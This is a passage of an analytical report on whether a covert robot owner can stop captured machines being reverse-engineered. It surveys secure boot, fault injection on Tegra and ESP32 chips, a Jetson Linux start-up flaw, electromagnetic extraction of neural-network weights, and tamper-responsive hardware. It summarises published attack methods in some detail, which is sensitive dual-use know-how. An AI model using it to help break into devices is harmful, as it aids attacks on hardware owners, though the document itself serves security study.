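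An automated analysis program then took about seven hours to list the software components in the HS175D's firmware, several of which were years out of date. The team found no encryption or signatures on either of the readable drones, and a debugging connection on the HS175D was unlocked. They did not try to work out how the drones fly. These are also beginners' drones from one manufacturer, so the owner of a secret population of robots should be able to protect their software much better.

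### Signed start-up code and encrypted storage

To keep the software private, an owner has to stop investigators from reading the storage directly and from running their own program on the robot's processor, because the processor can read the storage for them.

Secure boot is meant to stop the investigators' program from running. The owner signs each piece of software with a private key, which never leaves the owner's premises. The machine carries only the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. Investigators who copied every bit in the machine still couldn't sign a program of their own.

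Encryption is harder to get right, because the machine must contain the key to decrypt its own storage. Designers often put this key in the processor's fuses, tiny elements that the manufacturer or owner can permanently set. The processor's decryption circuit can use the key, but ordinary software can't read it. An investigator who clips a reader to the memory chip gets only scrambled data. Guessing a 256-bit key is hopeless, because trying half the possible keys would take about 2 × 10^51 years at a billion billion guesses a second.

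With both protections switched on, a typical machine starts like this:

1. The processor runs a short program that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the silicon.
2. This program loads the next program from the memory chip, decrypts it with the hidden key and checks its signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the second program runs and checks the operating system in the same way.
4. The operating system gets a key for the main disk from a protected program, and unlocks the weights, maps and recordings.

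If a check fails, the machine stops or restarts. Either protection is weak without the other.

| Secure boot | Encrypted storage | What an investigator with a working machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Read the storage and run altered software |
| Yes | No | Read the storage, but not run altered software |
| No | Yes | Possibly run a program that makes the processor decrypt the storage |
| Yes | Yes | Look for a flaw in the processor or in the signed software |

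Encryption also makes the condition of the captured machine more important. If a crash destroys the processor but not the memory chip, investigators can still read unencrypted software, but they may be unable to read encrypted software because the key was in the processor.

### Disturbing the processor

A processor works reliably only within certain limits of voltage and temperature. In fault injection, an investigator briefly pushes it outside those limits to try to make it skip or garble a particular instruction. For example, if the processor skips the instruction that would stop it after a failed signature check, it continues as though the signature were valid.

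In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues used this technique on the Nvidia Tegra X2, a chip found in Tesla's Autopilot hardware and Mercedes infotainment systems. They found a hidden loader, meant for Nvidia's own testing, in the chip's permanent start-up program. The loader accepted unsigned code over a serial cable, and only a check of the chip's fuses kept it switched off in chips sold to customers. The team used a transistor attached to the chip's power supply to drop the voltage briefly, so that the processor would take the wrong branch at that check.

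The hard part was timing the drop. The check happened somewhere in the first 172 milliseconds after a reset, and the team could time the drop in steps of 20 billionths of a second, which gave 8.6 million possible moments. Trying each one once would have taken about eight and a half days. But the team noticed a signal that appeared 4.42 milliseconds after the reset and always came after the check. This left 221,000 moments, which took about eight minutes to try once each. The first successes came after roughly eight hours. Once the team knew the right moment, they could repeat the attack in under ten seconds, and usually in under two.

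They then copied the protected start-up program and its keys, and decrypted the next program in the chain. They write that an attacker could go on to decrypt the software that a product's manufacturer added.

The team had advantages that an investigator with a captured robot might lack. They experimented on a development kit that anyone could buy and found leaked source code for the start-up programs of related chips. If a robot uses a commercial chip, an investigator can practise on bought copies and risk the captured one only once the method works. A custom chip would prevent this, unless the investigator had several of the robots.

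The X2's start-up program is fixed in the silicon, so Nvidia could not easily repair chips already in use. Nvidia suggested covering the circuit board with tough resin and metal shielding. Bittner and colleagues replied that an attacker interested in a single device might move the chip to a custom board. New chips can include circuits that detect voltage drops, and their software can repeat important checks so that skipping one instruction doesn't bypass them. Nvidia told the team that all its newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. The attack is therefore poor evidence about whether the same method would work on the newer Orin, which investigators found in the Molniya.

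Countermeasures can fail too, as they did on the ESP32, a cheap wireless chip in millions of devices. In 2019 researchers used voltage drops to bypass the first version's secure boot and read its keys. Espressif, the chip's maker, released a hardened revision, V3, in 2020. *Breaking Espressif's ESP32 V3* (Delvaux, Mune and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single electromagnetic pulse from a probe held over the chip can bypass both secure boot and encryption on V3.

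Without the key, they could alter the encrypted data on the memory chip but could not control what the data would become after decryption. Any change turned into random nonsense. However, the processor calculated a 32-bit checksum of part of this nonsense and printed it in an error message. The checksum, called a CRC, has a useful property. If ⊕ means comparing two strings of bits and writing 1 wherever they differ, then for inputs of the same length

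CRC(x₁ ⊕ x₂) = CRC(x₁) ⊕ CRC(x₂) ⊕ γ,

where γ is a constant. As a result, a given change to one encrypted block always flips the same bits of the checksum, whatever happens to the other blocks. The team measured which bits flipped for changes to 32 different blocks. They could then solve 32 simultaneous equations to find which changes to combine to produce any checksum they liked.

Delvaux and colleagues chose a checksum that was also the address of a routine in the chip's permanent memory. That routine gives access to the decrypted storage. A well-timed pulse made the processor treat the checksum as the address of its next instruction. In tuning tests, about 2% of pulses sent the processor where the team wanted, or about one success every 15 seconds at 3.4 attempts a second. The team says the flaws are in the hardware, so Espressif would have to produce a new revision to remove them.

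Another team had already beaten V3 in 2022 by recovering its encryption key, in one case just by measuring the chip's power use. So the hardened revision lasted about two years before the first published attack of this kind, while the X2, introduced in 2016, lasted about five. We can't tell from these two cases how often chips fail, since failed attacks are less likely to be published. But they give an owner reason to be cautious about relying on a manufacturer's assurance for 20 years.

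### The start-up flaw in Jetson Linux

An investigator may not need to disturb the processor if the signed software contains a mistake. In *Security Advisory* (3 September 2026), Kaiser, of the security company ONEKEY, described such a mistake in Jetson Linux, Nvidia's operating system for its Jetson computers, including the Orin.

Jetson Linux can encrypt the main disk and have a protected program supply the key during start-up. Before the disk is unlocked, a start-up script reads a settings file. Kaiser's team found that they could make the script read this file from an unencrypted part of the storage, and that the script ran some of the text in it as commands with full privileges. Someone with physical access to the machine could therefore add their own commands to the file. When these commands ran, the protected program was still supplying the disk key on request, so the team could get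 the key and decrypt the disk.

Secure boot did not help because the script was genuine Nvidia software. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered a program since its maker signed it, but the program may still contain a mistake.

Nvidia fixed the flaw by removing the operation that ran text as commands and making the script check the format of the settings. By the time Kaiser disclosed the flaw, Nvidia had released corrected versions for three of the four affected branches of the software. For owners who can't update immediately, Kaiser recommends blocking access to the start-up menu. He also advises owners who face skilled attackers to replace the default key in the chip's fuses with their own. This account comes from ONEKEY, which sells security services, but the company reports that Nvidia reproduced the flaw in June, and the fixes make this credible.

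Updates protect only the machines that an owner still controls. A captured drone keeps the software it had when it came down, so if its encryption holds today, an investigator can wait for somebody to find a flaw in that software or in the chip. Kaiser's team found the Jetson flaw on 13 May and published it less than four months later, so an investigator with a locked Jetson might not have had to wait long.

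Investigators can keep a captured machine until somebody publishes an attack that works on it, which is a serious problem for an owner who wants indefinite concealment. If the chance of such an attack being published is 10% each year, the chance that the software stays unread for 20 years is 0.9^20, or about 12%. That is far below the 95% standard, even if only one machine is lost. Nobody knows the true yearly chance for a well-designed robot, and a government's investigators may have attacks they never publish.

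The owner's position may be better than this for two reasons. The attacks on the Tegra X2, the ESP32 and Jetson Linux all needed a working processor, and many crashed machines won't have one. The machine might also erase its keys when somebody opens it, in which case a flaw discovered later in the start-up software wouldn't help the captor recover them.

### From code to behaviour

The copied storage contains both data and programs. Some of the data need little analysis. The investigators of the Molniya could look at its terrain images, and a list of target types is easy to understand once found. The programs are harder to understand because they are stored as machine code, the numbers that a processor executes.

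A disassembler translates these numbers into individual instructions, such as one that adds two values. A decompiler tries to reconstruct something closer to what the programmer wrote. But the names and explanatory comments have usually gone, and they are what make a program easy to read. For example, flight software often uses a formula like this one to correct the drone's position or speed:

f(t) = k_P e(t) + k_I Σ eᵢ Δt + k_D (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)/Δt + k_F · target(t)

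Here *e* is the difference between the target and what the drone's sensors measure, Δ*t* is the time between corrections, and the *k*s are constants that set how strongly the drone reacts. The first three terms respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error. The last term anticipates the target. In machine code, the formula becomes a few multiplications and additions on unnamed numbers. An analyst who has studied other flight controllers would probably recognise the pattern and could then read off the constants, but someone new to drones might spend days on it.

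Analysts can also watch a program run in an emulator, which imitates the robot's processor on an ordinary computer. They can pause the program, change an input and see what happens. But flight software reads sensors and controls motors, so the analyst has to imitate those as well. If the software waits for a reading from an unknown custom sensor, it may do nothing until somebody works out what the reading should look like.

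Delvaux and colleagues used a simpler version of this approach on a real ESP32. A debugger stopped the processor after every instruction and recorded what it was doing, which took less than two hours for the whole start-up. They compared a run with a correct checksum to one with a wrong checksum to see where the program behaved differently. However, they controlled the board, and this method would not work on a captured machine with locked debugging connections.

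Even readable source code takes work to understand. Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework*, studied ArduPilot, a flight program that runs on more than a million vehicles. Anyone can download its source code, but the team found its internal structure poorly documented. They read the code by hand, traced which parts call which others, and ran the program in a simulator.

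Researchers found that ArduPilot's software for multi-rotor drones turns a destination into motor commands through a series of controllers. One compares the drone's position with the target 50 times a second and sets a speed. Another compares the drone's actual speed with the set speed 100 times a second and sets an acceleration. The software converts that acceleration into a tilt, and two more controllers, each running 400 times a second, adjust the drone's angle and rate of rotation. The researchers then used this to study how someone could mislead a drone with commands it would accept as legitimate. An investigator who understood a captured robot equally well could look for similar weaknesses in it.

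The team had the names and comments, so their work shows only part of the effort that a compiled program would require. However, the owner of a hidden population might well use ArduPilot or something like it, because writing reliable flight software from scratch takes a long time. An investigator could then compile the public version, match it against the captured program and concentrate on the code that didn't match. An owner who wrote all the code privately would deny investigators this shortcut but would have to find and fix the mistakes without outside help. Judging by ArduPilot, there would be many. Konapalli and colleagues report that automated scans found 889 defects in it over four years, and 431 were still unresolved when the scans stopped in 2019.

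Disassembly and emulation don't fully explain a neural network. Investigators can find the code that runs the network and see that it multiplies the camera image by a very large set of weights, but reading the weights won't show them what the network might mistake for a propane tank or how it was trained. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the Molniya was trained in virtual reality, but the article gives no basis for this claim. Investigators who have the weights can at least run the network on test images. If the storage is locked, they may still be able to recover weights from the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions.

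### Help from AI models

AI language models can now suggest what decompiled code does and propose names for its parts. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They gave small compiled programs to 48 people, half novices and half experts, and compared their work with and without an AI assistant. With the assistant, the novices' rate of understanding roughly doubled and matched that of the experts, who gained little. Participants assessed functions containing well-known algorithms up to 2.4 times faster, but the assistant also gave some participants false or useless suggestions.

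For a captured robot, this probably means that AI helps most with the standard parts, such as the flight formula above, and less with anything the owner invented. Suppose 60% of an analysis consists of recognising standard algorithms and AI makes all of that work 2.4 times faster. The analysis then takes

0.4 + 0.6 / 2.4 = 65%

as long, so a ten-month job would take six and a half months. The real figure could be quite different. A robot's firmware is much larger than the test programs, 2.4 was the best case, and the participants used models that are already old. Newer ones may save considerably more time.

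If investigators finish a few months sooner, it makes almost no difference to an owner who hopes for 20 years of secrecy, but it could matter a great deal to one who only needs them to understand the machine too late. The researchers at the Ukrainian defence ministry institution told The Kyiv Independent that they usually take four to six months to develop an effective countermeasure, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three. If all of that time were spent on software analysis, cutting it to 65% of its length would leave about 2.6 to 3.9 months, so the Ukrainians would sometimes be ready before the next modification but often still be late.

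## Extracting a trained neural network

A neural network trained to recognise lorries for an attack drone contains weights rather than written rules, and no single weight means "lorry". If a programmer had instead tried to write rules about wheels, cargo beds and proportions, an analyst could find those rules by decompiling the program.

Investigators can copy the weights and run the network on test pictures even if they don't understand how it works, which limits how much its obscurity protects the owner. EfficientNet-B0, a fairly small image-recognition network, has about 5.3 million weights, which take up roughly 5 megabytes at one byte each. The investigators also need the code that prepares the camera image, and they have to work out what the outputs mean, since output number 7 could stand for a lorry or a tent. They can't rule out that the network reacts to something they never thought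 to show it, though the owner's engineers have much the same problem.

Investigators can read the file that holds the network's weights if the storage is unencrypted, as Ukrainian officials say of the Molniya, or if secure boot fails. They can also calculate the weights from signals they measure leaking from the chip while the network runs, or feed the machine inputs and train their own network to give the same outputs. Reading the file is by far the best option because it gives every weight exactly, so the other two methods matter mainly when the owner has protected the storage well.

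### Calculating a weight from leaked signals

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025), in *BarraCUDA*, recovered weights from Nvidia Jetson computers, the family found in the V2U and the Molniya, by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The attack works because a chip can't do a long sum in one step. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, and the chip keeps a running total as it goes. If *wᵢ* are the weights, *xᵢ* the inputs and *zᵢ* the total so far, then

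zᵢ₊₁ = wᵢxᵢ + zᵢ, starting from z₀ = 0.

The chip stores each total as a row of ones and zeros. When a new total replaces the old one, some bits flip, and each flip uses a little energy. The chip's power use and electromagnetic field therefore depend slightly on the total, which depends on the secret weight.

A recording of the signal during one run of the network is a *trace*. To recover the weights, the investigators

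1. run the network on many known inputs and record a trace for each,
2. guess a value for the first weight and calculate the total it would produce for each input,
3. turn each total into a predicted signal, by counting either its ones or the bits that have changed since the previous total,
4. repeat this for every possible value, and keep the one whose predictions correlate best with the traces,
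5. use the recovered weight to calculate the next total, and move on to the next weight.

Suppose they already know that the first weight is 2 and that the second is 2, 3 or 5. They try four pairs of inputs and, for simplicity, predict the signal by counting ones. Each cell below gives the total, its binary form and the number of ones.

| Inputs x₀, x₁ | If w₁ = 2 | If w₁ = 3 | If w₁ = 5 | Measured signal |
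|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 6 = 110 (2) | 8 = 1000 (1) | 12 = 1100 (2) | 3.1 |
| 1, 1 | 4 = 100 (1) | 5 = 101 (2) | 7 = 111 (3) | 4.9 |
| 2, 1 | 6 = 110 (2) | 7 = 111 (3) | 9 = 1001 (2) | 7.2 |
| 3, 3 | 12 = 1100 (2) | 15 = 1111 (4) | 21 = 10101 (3) | 8.8 |
| Correlation with the signal | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.39 | |

The predictions for a weight of 3 rise and fall with the measurements almost perfectly, so the investigators keep 3.

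A 16-bit weight has about 35,000 possible values between −5 and 5, the range that Horvath and colleagues searched. An image network applies its weights in small groups called kernels, and a kernel in the first layer might have 27 weights. Guessing all 27 at once would take more than 10^122 tries, but guessing them one at a time takes fewer than a million.

As with fault injection, the investigators need a working processor and preferably a second, identical one to practise on. They also need to know the network's exact inputs, so on a captured robot they would probably replace the camera's signal with their own pictures. They must also know the network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers.

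### What BarraCUDA recovered

The team removed the heatsinks from two Jetson models and held a small probe near the capacitors beside the chip. Their main target was a version of EfficientNet-B0.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
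| Time to collect the traces | 10 days | 1 day |

Even the larger of these sets of weights is well under 1% of a network with 5.3 million. Once the team had aligned the traces, they needed about six minutes to calculate each 16-bit weight. At that speed, calculating 5.3 million weights would take one computer 60 years, but 1,000 computers only about three weeks. Horvath and colleagues say that they lacked the computing resources to extract a full network, but that a well-funded company or state would have enough.

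That estimate depends on their expectation that deeper layers would not need more traces. They also gave the network random weights instead of training it, so it could not recognise anything. In deeper layers, the Orin Nano adds four products at a time, so an investigator would have to guess four 8-bit weights together, from about 4.3 billion combinations. The team suggests choosing inputs that set three of the four products to zero. This worked in a test on a single layer, but they had not shown that it would work deep inside a network.

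Several of the same researchers have since attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in larger networks. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) reports extracting weights from a two-layer network running on these cores. The researchers got more from each trace by modelling all the chip's parallel calculations and by combining several totals that depend on the same weight. They also detected leakage from a graphics processor a metre away, through glass, though that range hardly matters to a captor, who can put the probe right on the chip.

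*Kraken* also points out that an investigator may not need to extract every weight. Developers often take a public network and adjust a small part of it for their own purpose. Their secret weights would then be far fewer, because anyone could download the rest.

How much a chip leaks depends heavily on how many calculations it does at once. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a microcontroller that does one multiplication at a time. The attack recovered a 32-bit weight exactly in 99% of attempts with 171 traces, and in every attempt with 263 or more. This was a single weight in the first layer of a tiny network, and the researchers had first recorded 50,000 traces on the same board with weights they knew. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack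 using the power consumption of a whole chip could no longer identify the correct weights once eight units were multiplying in parallel. Investigators could get around this with a probe that picks up only a few of the units.

A very small robot, such as a one-gram flyer, has little room for a highly parallel chip, so it may leak information about its neural network far more clearly than a hand-sized drone would.

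### Why deeper layers are harder

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) makes the prospects look much worse for investigators. Horvath, Batina and Yarom worked on both this paper and BarraCUDA. The paper simulates the attack instead of measuring a chip, and the simulated attacker learns exactly how many bits are set or change at every step. If the attack is hard even with this information, better measuring equipment can't make it easy.

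They compared three image networks with AES, the standard encryption method, which researchers have attacked in this way for decades.

| Target | Layers | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|
| AES key | Not applicable | Fewer than 10 for the exact key |
| Small image network | 8 | 5,000 for an approximate copy, more than 150,000 for an exact one |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 for an approximate copy |
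| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

Data vary less in deeper layers, which is one reason for the difference. A network that recognises lorries has to give the same answer for thousands of different pictures of lorries, so it discards their differences. Many networks also replace every negative result with zero before passing it on. If the input to a deep weight is zero in every trace, the product is zero whatever the weight is, so the traces contain no information about that weight.

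Random weights make this worse. When Qaiss and colleagues drew the weights at random between −5 and 5, as in BarraCUDA, the values inside the network grew too large for 16-bit numbers from the fourth layer on, and extraction failed. BarraCUDA's assumption that depth makes no difference is therefore probably wrong for both random and trained networks. Investigators can recover some of the lost variety by using realistic pictures instead of random dots. Because a network applies the same kernel all over a picture, they can also choose the spot where the inputs vary most. With 40,000 traces, the attack on VGG-11 failed using the same spot throughout but succeeded using the best spot for each weight.

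Rounding is the other reason. A 16-bit floating-point number has only about three significant digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers get larger. The gap is about 0.001 between 1 and 2, but about 0.008 between 8 and 16. With an input of 1, the neighbouring weights 0.5 and roughly 0.5005 give different results when the chip adds to a running total of zero. When the running total is 8, both give exactly 8.5, as do 23 other weights.

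Another picture may produce a smaller total that separates the two weights, but such pictures become rare as the sum gets longer. Qaiss and colleagues found that the closest wrong guess for the second weight in a kernel gave the same total for about half of all inputs. For late weights in a long kernel, the figure approached 100%. AES doesn't have this problem, because its designers made sure a small change in the key scrambles the result.

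Adding a little noise raised the number of traces needed by about a hundredfold, even for the eight-layer network. To estimate the noise in a real measurement, the team adjusted the simulation until its success rate was consistent with BarraCUDA's results. This gave noise with a standard deviation of 850. If the 16 bits of a total were like coin flips, the number of ones would have a standard deviation of 2, so the noise would be around 425 times as large as the signal.

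With that much noise, the team's attack on a trained EfficientNet-B0 exactly recovered only 33.9% of the 864 weights in the first layer and 1.74% of those in the second after 12.24 million traces. Fully recovering even the first layer would therefore take well over ten million traces.

Without noise, going from eight layers to eleven quadrupled the number of traces needed. If this growth continued, ResNet-18 would need about 2 million. The simulated attack with 200,000 traces cost more than $5,000 in computing time, so ten times as many might cost around $50,000, which a government could easily afford. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that depth alone would not stop a determined investigator. Noise is a much bigger obstacle. The team doubts that better measurements and more traces will be enough to extract a full network and thinks it will take new methods.

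On this evidence, a large 16-bit vision network behind well-protected storage is fairly safe from extraction by measurement today. But Qaiss and colleagues did not test networks that use integers, which have no floating-point rounding and might be easier to extract. Designers often choose integers for small devices to save memory and power. Counting on 20 years without the new methods would also be rash, because the first version of BarraCUDA came out only in 2023.

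### When an approximate copy is enough

A copy of a neural network can work as well as the original even if thousands of its weights are slightly wrong, whereas an encryption key with one wrong bit decrypts nothing. The copy of the eight-layer network made from 5,000 traces had many wrong weights but classified pictures about as accurately as the original, at roughly 84%.

The rounding that hides a weight's exact value also makes a small error in the copied weight mostly harmless. If two weights nearly always give the same total, it hardly matters which one the copy uses. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible step, over 80% of the totals were identical again within a few more additions. Larger errors can also vanish, for instance when the right and wrong results are both negative and the network replaces both with zero.

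In some copies, the attack got the sign of every weight for one type of object wrong, so the copy consistently failed to recognise that type. But this error is easy to notice with a few labelled pictures, and flipping the signs back repairs it.

An approximate copy is also good enough to fool the machine. With the weights, investigators can calculate how to change a picture slightly so that the network misclassifies it. In the experiment, each colour value changed by at most 5 steps out of 255, which people would barely notice. Misleading pictures made with the 5,000-trace copy fooled the original about as often as those made with an exact copy, and more often than those made with a separate network trained for the same task. These were digital changes to small pictures, and fooling a moving camera is harder. Still, the people in Zaporizhzhia who propped plastic sheeting around propane tanks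 had to guess what would work, and even a rough copy of the drone's network would have let them test the sheeting first.

If an extraction fails partway, investigators can still keep the early layers they have recovered and train the remaining ones themselves. In the team's tests, recovering more layers reduced the number of labelled pictures needed to match the original network's accuracy.

### Imitating a network from its answers

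Investigators who can't read the file or measure the chip can connect their own video source in place of the camera, record how the machine responds, and train a new network on the results. Companies that offer networks over the internet try to prevent this by limiting each customer's queries or making the outputs less precise. Query limits are hard to enforce on a captured machine. At 30 images a second, investigators could collect 2.6 million responses a day for as long as the hardware lasts.

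Investigators might even be able to calculate some networks' weights from their outputs. In a network that replaces negative values with zero, the output bends sharply where an internal value becomes positive. Someone who finds enough of these bends can work out the weights. But Qaiss and colleagues note that this method has required high-precision arithmetic, usually 64-bit, and relatively small or simple networks, so it would not work on the larger 16-bit networks they studied.

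A robot's responses also contain less information than those of an ordinary image classifier, which might give a score for each of a thousand objects. If the only visible response is whether the robot attacks, each picture reveals at most one bit, while 5.3 million 8-bit weights contain about 42 million bits. Recovering all the weights exactly would therefore take at least 42 million pictures, or 16 days at 30 a second, even with perfectly chosen pictures, though a useful imitation could need far fewer.

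Choosing the pictures is the harder problem. If a robot reacts only to one particular person, a network trained on its responses to ordinary street scenes will learn to ignore everybody. If one picture in 10 million triggers a reaction, a full day of random pictures has only a 23% chance of including one, and a single example would do little to train the imitation. Someone with the weights could search more efficiently by calculating which changes to a picture bring the network closer to reacting and making those changes step by step.

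Imitation therefore works best for behaviour that the machine shows all the time, such as keeping its balance or avoiding walls, and worst for the rare behaviour that the owner most wants to hide.

### Protecting the weights while they are in use

An owner can keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the accelerator, the part of a chip that does the network's arithmetic. The accelerator decrypts a few weights at a time, uses them and discards them. An investigator who took over the operating system, as Kaiser's team did on the Jetson, would find only encrypted weights in storage and main memory. Decryption should add little overhead. A 5-megabyte network that handles 30 pictures a second needs about 160 megabytes decrypted per second, which a dedicated circuit can manage easily.

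But the accelerator still has to multiply by the real weights, so the running totals leak as before. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, cite an attack by Gongye and colleagues on an accelerator that AMD-Xilinx supplies in encrypted form, and say that such attacks have recovered networks with high accuracy. But Brosch and colleagues say the same attack recovered weights only from the simplest kind of kernel, and only in the first two layers.

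If the weights are encrypted, an investigator can also measure the circuit that decrypts them. In the noise-free simulation, extracting an AES key took fewer than ten traces, while extracting the networks took thousands. The key could be much easier to extract than the network, and the investigator could then use it to decrypt every weight exactly. Chip designers have spent decades learning to protect AES from such measurements, so a well-protected circuit would be far harder to attack than the simulated one. Even so, researchers extracted the encryption key from the hardened ESP32 by measuring its power use.

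Other defences disguise the leakage. Kurian and colleagues developed one for Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator that its users can't modify. They train several interchangeable versions of each layer, each with different weights, and the device picks one version of each layer at random on each run. Ten layers with three versions each give 59,049 combinations, so an investigator no longer measures the same weights in every trace.

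To test the defence, the team compared traces from one fixed input with traces from random inputs. If the averages μ differ by more than chance would explain, the chip is leaking. The usual measure is

t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r),

where *f* stands for fixed, *r* for random, σ² is the variance and *N* the number of traces. A score above 4.5 counts as a leak. In the second layer of a small test network, two versions of each layer reduced the score from 312 to 101. Since *t* grows with the square root of the number of traces, an investigator could get back to 312 by recording about 9.5 times as many. This is a nuisance for someone who can keep the machine for years, but hardly a barrier.

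A stronger setting with eight very different versions brought most of the second layer's scores below 4.5. However, the team recorded only 20,000 traces for that test, and the scores would have been about 2.2 times higher with the 100,000 used in the earlier one. The first layer's score still reached 42. Kurian and colleagues attribute this to the inputs, which an investigator would already know, so this leakage may not help anyone find the weights. They tested for detectable leakage, which isn't the same as trying to extract the weights.

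The protected networks lost at most 1.3 percentage points of accuracy, but they ran 2.6 to 5.6 times slower and took up to 4.3 times the space. A version of EfficientNet with only its first two layers protected grew by 4%, but needed 62 milliseconds per picture instead of 19.5. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel 1.2 metres between pictures instead of 0.4, which could matter if it has to dodge branches.

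On a simple microcontroller, the owner can instead shuffle the order of the multiplications, so that the investigator doesn't know which weight the chip is using at any moment. As a rule of thumb, shuffling *n* operations multiplies the number of traces the investigator needs by up to *n*². The first layer of the network that Fillo and colleagues attacked has 35 multiplications, so shuffling them could raise the number of traces needed from 171 to about 210,000. Horvath and colleagues collected up to 3 million traces from the Orin Nano in a day.

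## Hardware that destroys its secrets when opened

Shuffling and similar defences make an investigator record more traces, but someone who can keep a captured machine for years has time to record them. For stronger protection, an owner can build the machine to erase its keys when someone opens it.

### Evidence, resistance and response

*Tamper evidence* means opening a device leaves a visible mark, such as a torn seal. *Tamper resistance* makes the device hard to open, for example with a strong case or tough resin. *Tamper response* means the device reacts when somebody opens it, usually by erasing its keys. A seal only helps an owner who can inspect the device afterwards, as a bank can every morning, so it doesn't help the owner of a lost robot, who will probably never see it again.

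The US standards agency NIST sets requirements for the devices that federal agencies use to store keys and encrypt data. Its current standard, FIPS 140-3, has four levels of increasing security. The table gives the main physical requirements for each level. The entries for Levels 1 to 3 are based on a summary by the testing company atsec (2019).

| Level | Main physical requirement | Effect on someone with a captured device |
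|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Almost none |
| 2 | Opaque covering and tamper evidence | Leaves marks that the owner won't see |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating, with a response when someone opens a cover or door | May erase the keys, depending on the way in |
| 4 | Detection and response on every side, with protection against abnormal temperature and voltage | Should erase the keys whichever way in they choose |

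A lost robot needs something like Level 4, because investigators can cut into it wherever they like. But even a Level 4 certificate means only that a device passed a laboratory's tests, not that it would survive 20 years of attacks by a government's engineers.

### How a module detects an intruder

Banks keep the keys for checking card PINs in a sealed computer called a hardware security module. In a typical design, a flexible film surrounds the circuit board. A long, thin conductor runs back and forth across the film, with gaps too narrow for an ordinary drill to pass through. The manufacturer may set the whole package in resin so that peeling away the film breaks the conductor. A monitoring circuit passes a small current through it. If somebody cuts the conductor or presses two stretches of it together, the electrical resistance changes and the circuit erases the keys.

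The module keeps its encryption key in a small memory that needs power to hold its contents, and uses the key to encrypt everything else. The key may be only 256 bits long. Overwriting it takes microseconds, whereas overwriting a 128-gigabyte drive at 500 megabytes a second would take more than four minutes.

Cutting the power is less reliable than overwriting, because memory takes time to fade, especially when it is cold. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) reports that ordinary computer memory cooled to about −50 °C lost less than 1% of its bits in ten minutes without power. A module therefore needs a temperature sensor that triggers the erasure before the memory gets too cold. Voltage sensors can detect some fault-injection attempts. Memory that holds the same bits for years can also keep a faint physical trace of them, so some designs regularly swap the key's ones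 and zeros.

### Keys from manufacturing variations

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, produces a key from tiny differences between chips of the same design. A common type uses ordinary memory cells. Each cell has two nearly identical halves that push it toward opposite values when the power comes on, and small manufacturing differences make most cells start with the same value almost every time. A chip can therefore recreate its key from these starting values at each start, without storing it while off. The pattern of values differs from chip to chip, so each chip has its own key.

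Some cells start with the wrong value, however. If each cell has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of getting all 256 bits of a key right is 0.95^256, or about one in 500,000. Designers therefore use several cells for each key bit. When the chip first creates the key, it repeats each bit to form a codeword *c*, compares that with the cells' pattern *w*, and stores the difference

h = w ⊕ c,

where ⊕ again marks with a 1 each place where two strings of bits differ. Suppose three cells start as 101 and the key bit is 1, so the codeword is 111. The chip stores 010. If the cells later start as 111, combining them with 010 gives 101, and a majority vote recovers the 1. With 15 cells per bit, the whole key would come out wrong only about once in 21,000 starts. If the cells are random enough, someone who reads *h* still can't work out the key.

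Researchers have cloned physically unclonable functions (PUFs), despite their name. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013), Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues read one chip's start-up pattern from the faint light its transistors emitted. They then used a focused ion beam, a microscopic cutting tool, to alter a second chip so that it started with the same pattern.

Other PUFs answer many challenges, for example by racing two signals along paths that the challenge selects. *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that learned to predict the answers of a simulated 64-stage PUF with 99.9% accuracy after about 18,000 examples. This attack requires the PUF's answers, which a chip would not normally output if it used them only to make an internal key.

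A PUF hides the key only while the power is off. The chip recreates the key whenever it starts, so an investigator who can switch on the chip in a captured robot can attack the key while it is in use. An ordinary PUF also doesn't detect that somebody has opened the case.

Two designs try to add that protection. *B-TREPID* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2018) derives the key from tiny electrical variations in the mesh. Drilling through the mesh changes those variations, so the device can't recreate the key the next time it starts. The design needs no battery while the device is off. Hunt-Schroeder's University of Vermont dissertation proposes a PUF that permanently corrupts its own key by damaging its wiring and insulation. His colleague Tian Xia told the newspaper Seven Days that the military might use such a chip for data that should exist only until a mission ends. But the chip needs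 power to damage itself, and a crashed robot may have none.

### A bank's module and a small drone

Tamper response is much easier to provide in a bank than in a drone.

| | Bank security module | Drone of 300 grams |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Mains, with a battery for outages and transport | A battery that flying drains in about half an hour |
| Surroundings | Locked, air-conditioned room | Frost, vibration and hard landings |
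| Mass available for protection | Hundreds of grams or more | Perhaps 10–20 grams |
| Cost | Often more than $10,000 | Must suit a machine the owner can afford to lose |
| After a false alarm | Staff reload the keys from a backup | The owner may lose the machine |

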